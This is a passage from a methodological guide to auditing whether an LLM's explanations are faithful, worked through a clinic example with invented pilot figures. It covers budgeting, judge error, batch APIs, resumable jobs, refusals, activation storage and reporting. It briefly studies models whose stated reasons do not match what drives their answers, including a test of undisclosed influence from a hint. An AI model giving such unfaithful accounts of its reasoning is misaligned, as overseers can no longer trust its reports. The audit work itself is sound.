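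The remaining advantage was small but statistically clear in all five families, and detecting it took thousands of pairs. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no such advantage when they trained models to predict behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports an average AUROC of 0.907 for a model trained to report on its own behaviour, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. The larger models differ from the first in many other ways, so the gap may not come from self-knowledge alone.

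More pairs from the same seven datasets would also do little to show how well explanations work on a new task. The average NSG varied by 36.8 points between datasets, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. If the seven were a random sample of tasks, the average over all such tasks would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, even with unlimited pairs from each dataset. Spreading the same 7,000 pairs over 28 datasets, with 250 from each, would reduce that uncertainty to between 5 and 6 points.

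## How is a notebook experiment extended to thousands of prompts?

Suppose a clinic hears about the 12 mismatches in 40 and wants to estimate the rate for its own patients to within about 3 percentage points, on a budget of $350. The target model is Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving short answers. At batch prices, a check with two answers and a verdict costs 0.7 cents, while a person's verdict takes a minute and costs 50 cents. The results at each step below are invented to show the arithmetic.

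### Writing down the claim

Before running anything, the auditor writes down three things:

- The claim is that when the model singles out one feature as the reason for its answer, changing that feature will change the answer.
- The population is the patients the clinic will see next year. Last year's 25,000 descriptions stand in for them, one per patient.
- A mismatch occurs when the explanation implies that the answer should change but it stays the same. A table fixes every edit in advance. For example, if the model says yes because of the patient's age, the new age is always 35.

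Two people then apply this rule independently to the 40 notebook cases, which costs $40. They disagree on nine, and seven of those nine explanations name two features together, such as age and cholesterol. They decide that the audit will cover only explanations that name only one feature and will count the others separately. The 40 cases stay out of the final estimate, because someone picked them by hand and the raters adjusted the rule to fit them.

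### A pilot with 100 prompts

The auditor draws 100 new descriptions at random and runs the whole check ten times on each. The 1,000 checks cost $7 and provide several numbers for planning:

- The yield is 90%, since 900 checks produce a usable verdict.
- The judge reports mismatches in about a third of the usable checks.
- Run-to-run variance is 0.15. The variance of the prompts' average scores is 0.077, and subtracting 0.15/9 for the noise left in nine usable runs gives a between-prompt variance of 0.06.
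- Two answers to the same unedited description disagree 4% of the time.

Most of the run-to-run variance comes from the explanations, since the model usually gives the same answer but names age as the reason in one run and cholesterol in another. Chance changes in the answer let about 4% of wrong explanations pass, so a measured mismatch rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%.

The auditor next measures how often the judge, which should be a different model from the target, is wrong. For $45, a person labels one usable check from each of 90 prompts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge misses three of the 27 mismatches the person finds and wrongly flags six other checks, so it is wrong in 10% of cases, with an interval from 5% to 18%. At these prices, a judge saves money only if it is wrong in fewer than about 21% of cases, so this one passes. If it had been wrong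 in 30%, the auditor would have had to rewrite the judge's instructions and test it on new labels, or pay people to judge everything.

### A test that should stop at the pilot

The clinic also asks whether the model discloses when a colleague's opinion changes its answer. The auditor runs a cue test on 200 descriptions, with reasoning, for a separate $16.50. The model answers each description twice without a hint and once with a note that a colleague favours the opposite answer.

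Nine answers switch to the colleague's opinion with the note, and eight switch without it. The note's net effect is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval that reaches about 4.5 points.

If the true effect is 0.5 points, finding 100 genuine switches would take 20,000 descriptions and cost $1,650. The same sample would also produce about 800 chance switches, and subtracting those would leave the number of genuine switches uncertain by roughly 80 either way. The auditor should not scale this test. The pilot's finding that the note rarely changes the answer is already useful to the clinic.

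### Fixing the design

The auditor has spent $92 and sets aside $7 to repeat the pilot at the end, which leaves $251 for the main audit.

Descriptions from the clinic's records are free, so one run per prompt is best. Under the formula for dividing money between prompts and human labels, the best share of usable checks to label is about 12%. Each prompt then costs 6.1 cents on average, including its share of the labelling cost, so $251 pays for about 4,100 prompts. Rounding down to 4,000 leaves $7 for repeated requests.

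Then the auditor freezes everything that could affect the result: the exact model version, the instructions, the temperature, the table of edits, and the judge and its instructions. The auditor also saves the list of sampled prompts and writes the analysis code, testing it on the pilot data. In the plan, the auditor specifies one main result, the corrected mismatch rate, and one comparison, between women and men. If half the patients are women, that comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 8.5 points or more. The auditor treats anything else noticed in the data as a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

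### Running it in batches

The edit depends on the feature named in the model's explanation, so the auditor can't submit everything at once. The work takes three rounds: original answers, edited answers and verdicts.

According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can hold 100,000 requests or 256 MB, whichever comes first, and most batches finish within an hour. Requests still waiting after 24 hours expire, and the customer doesn't pay for them. OpenAI's *Batch API* gives limits of 50,000 requests or 200 MB, with a single model per file. A round of 4,000 requests is about 20 MB, well within both providers' limits. The whole audit will probably take an afternoon, or three days at worst.

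Anthropic recommends trying one ordinary request before submitting a batch, to catch formatting errors. It also reports that typically 30% to 98% of batched requests benefit from caching. That range is too wide to plan around, so this budget includes no savings from caching.

### The budget and the expected interval

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two people label the notebook cases | 80 labels | $40 |
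| Pilot | 1,000 checks | $7 |
| Human labels for the pilot | 90 labels | $45 |
| Main audit | 4,000 checks | $28 |
| Human labels for the main audit | 432 labels | $216 |
| Repeat of the pilot | 1,000 checks | $7 |
| Reserve for repeated requests | | $7 |
| Total | | $350 |

Human labeling accounts for $301 of this, for about ten hours of work. The table leaves out the cost of the time spent writing the software, which could easily exceed everything else in a first audit.

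If the main audit resembles the pilot, 3,600 checks will be usable and the judge will flag mismatches in 33.3% of them. Prediction-powered inference, using the 432 human labels and weighting the judge's verdicts at 0.75, should then give a mismatch rate of 30%, with an interval from 27% to 33%. The notebook's interval ran from 18% to 45%.

Getting the same margin from human labels alone would take about 900 labels and cost around $460, compared with $244 for the main audit. Doubling the main audit would reduce the margin to 2.1 points.

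The repeat pilot checks whether the provider changed the model in the meantime. It has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points. A smaller change could go unnoticed, which is one reason to finish the main audit within a few days.

### From a notebook loop to a resumable job

A notebook usually sends one prompt, waits for the answer, adds it to a list in memory and moves on. If the connection fails at prompt 2,300, the program stops, and closing the notebook loses the list. The auditor then has to pay to run the same prompts again, and the new answers will differ from those already read.

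A resumable job gives every request a permanent name, such as "patient-0412_edited_run-03". It saves each response to disk as soon as it arrives, and checks for a saved response before sending a request. After an interruption, the auditor restarts the program, which sends only the requests that have no saved response.

The names also let a program match each answer to its request, which is necessary because OpenAI warns that the answers in a batch may come back in a different order from the requests. A program that matches them by position could attach one patient's explanation to another patient's answers, and the mismatches would look like failures of the model. Both providers delete results after about a month, so the auditor should download them promptly.

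Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), handles much of this automatically. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* explains that running the same command again continues unfinished work, and that the auditor can add more runs per prompt later. Prompts need stable names here too. If the auditor relies on Inspect's automatic numbering and shuffles the prompts outside Inspect, the program may not detect that the numbers now refer to different prompts. For larger jobs, UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists tools for splitting one task among several machines, merging their records and setting cost limits.

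Inspect can also submit requests through the providers' batch services. By default it puts 100 requests in a batch, according to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*, so a round of 4,000 becomes 40 batches unless the auditor raises the limit. Tasks with many steps can take hours or days, according to the same page, because each step may have to wait for a new batch. Batch processing therefore suits the three rounds of this audit but not CHIVE's step-by-step investigations.

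The auditor should generate all the answers first and judge them afterwards. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to save answers and score them later. If the judge is faulty, the auditor can redo 4,000 verdicts on the same answers from the target model for $8 at batch prices.

### Failures and refusals

Some requests will fail and some answers will be unusable. A notebook user often skips these cases or tries again until something works, and both habits can bias the result. The main audit might end like this:

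| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Usable verdict | 3,600 |
| Explanation singles out no feature | 240 |
| Model refuses to answer | 80 |
| Request still fails after three attempts | 40 |
| Judge's verdict is still unreadable after a second attempt | 40 |

The corrected rate of 30% amounts to 1,080 mismatches in 3,600 usable checks. The claim doesn't cover the 240 explanations that single out no feature. The other 160 cases are missing data, and the rate including them would be between 28.7% if none were mismatches and 33.0% if all were. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With 1,600 missing cases, we could learn very little from the audit, even if the interval around the usable cases were narrow.

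UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that, by default, Inspect counts a refusal that the scorer labels "no answer" as 0 and includes it in the average. This suits an exam, where 0 means wrong, but in an audit that scores a mismatch as 1, it counts every refusal as a faithful explanation. If the model refused a fifth of the time, a mismatch rate of 30% among the prompts it answered would appear as 24%.

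Averaging can also hide unscored runs. In UK AISI's example, one run of a prompt gets a score of 1 and another gets no verdict. The prompt's average is 1 and the count of unscored prompts is zero, so an auditor has to count the unscored runs before averaging.

Retrying is safe when the error has nothing to do with the prompt, such as a network failure. But if some types of prompt cause more errors, retries give those prompts extra chances to produce an acceptable answer, so UK AISI's *Handling Errors* recommends comparing the results of retried samples with the others. A simple rule is to retry only when no answer arrives, not when the answer is a refusal or is hard to read. Inspect's option for retrying errors can also rerun the target model when only the judge's request failed, which is another reason to judge saved answers separately.

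Counts don't reveal every fault, so someone should also read a random sample of the records. UK AISI found refusals and faulty tool use when it analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own safety tests (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*).

### What to store

The auditor should keep every request and response in full, with the model version, settings, seed, date and any error message. One check involves about 4,200 tokens, or roughly 17 KB. The main audit and both pilots total about 100 MB, which is small enough to store in full.

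Inspect saves the raw exchange with the provider only for errors and the first few calls to each model, unless the auditor turns on full logging. UK AISI's *Log Files* also notes that in batch mode Inspect doesn't record the provider's request numbers, which help when asking the provider about a particular answer.

A model's internal activations take up far more space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 262 KB per token. The table shows the storage needed for 4,000 original and 4,000 edited descriptions of 1,000 tokens each.

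| What the auditor keeps | One description | 8,000 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns of all heads | 2 GB | 16 TB |
| Output of every layer at every token | 262 MB | 2.1 TB |
| Output of every layer at the last token | 262 KB | 2.1 GB |
| One number per attention head and MLP | 4 KB | 34 MB |

In a notebook with 40 prompts, saving everything is often easiest. With thousands, the program should calculate what the audit needs while the activations are still in memory, save that and discard the rest. If the auditor later needs something else, they can get it by running the same weights on the saved prompts.

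Attribution graphs also need to be pruned before they are stored. A full table of the effects among 7,500 features has about 56 million entries. At four bytes each, that is 225 MB per graph, or 900 GB for 4,000 graphs. A pruned graph that keeps one in 500 connections takes a little over 1 MB, including a record of which two features each connection joins.

### Running an open model

If the target's weights are free to download, vLLM, an open-source program that answers many requests at once, can generate the text. By default, it doesn't guarantee the same output when a job is repeated. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that makes each answer independent of the other requests being processed, but the setting is in beta and may slow the program down. Even with it, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, vLLM guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version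 of the program.

vLLM's random seed is 0 unless the auditor changes it, so starting the same pilot job ten times may produce ten copies of one run. The run-to-run variance would then appear to be 0 instead of 0.15, and the between-prompt variance 0.21 instead of 0.06. The auditor can avoid this by giving each run its own seed and recording it.

Many notebooks that study a model's internals use TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations. Older versions rebuilt each model inside the library, which delayed support for new models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that wraps the model's original code and supports about 9,000 models. The April 2026 release has no built-in option for spreading a model over several GPUs. A single GPU with 80 GB of memory holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, and fewer when it also has to store activations.

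Moving an old notebook to the new version can also change its numbers. The library used to adjust a model's weights when loading it, but now loads them unchanged. The TransformerLens migration guide explains how to turn the old adjustments back on. After the move, an auditor should rerun the original 40 prompts and compare the activations with the old ones before continuing.

An auditor whose GPUs are too small for a model may be able to study it with nnsight, a library described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024). The auditor writes an experiment once and can run it locally or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service where large models are already loaded. It helps to reduce the activations there before downloading them. For a 1,000-token description, the layer outputs of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1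 take up about 1.3 GB, but those at the last token take up only 1.3 MB. Access is free with a key from NDIF, which hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, among other models. An auditor who needs a model it doesn't host, or whose patient records must not leave the clinic, can't use the service.

The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues builds attribution graphs for one prompt at a time. It can run from a command line as well as a notebook, so a resumable job can call it for each prompt, but loading the model once and keeping it in memory is faster. The Gemma 3 models, which include the largest model the library supports, work only through nnsight, an option that Hanna and colleagues describe as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The time experts need to read the graphs still limits the number of prompts more than computation does.

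### What to report

Another group can repeat the audit if the report states:

1. the claim, the population, the rule for a mismatch and the table of edits;
2. where the prompts came from, how the auditor sampled them, and which ones share a template or a patient;
3. the exact versions of the target model and the judge, the full instructions given to each, the temperature, the seeds and the dates of the first and last requests;
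4. for a model the auditor ran, the hardware and software versions;
5. the number of prompts, edits and runs, with a count of every outcome and every retry;
6. how many cases people labelled, how the auditor chose them, how often the raters agreed, and how often the judge missed a mismatch or raised a false alarm;
7. the mismatch rate before and after correction, the formula for the interval, and any departure from the plan;
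8. the cost in tokens, money, GPU time and hours of human work;
9. where to find the code, prompts, responses and verdicts, or, if patient records have to stay private, an artificial set of descriptions on which the code runs.
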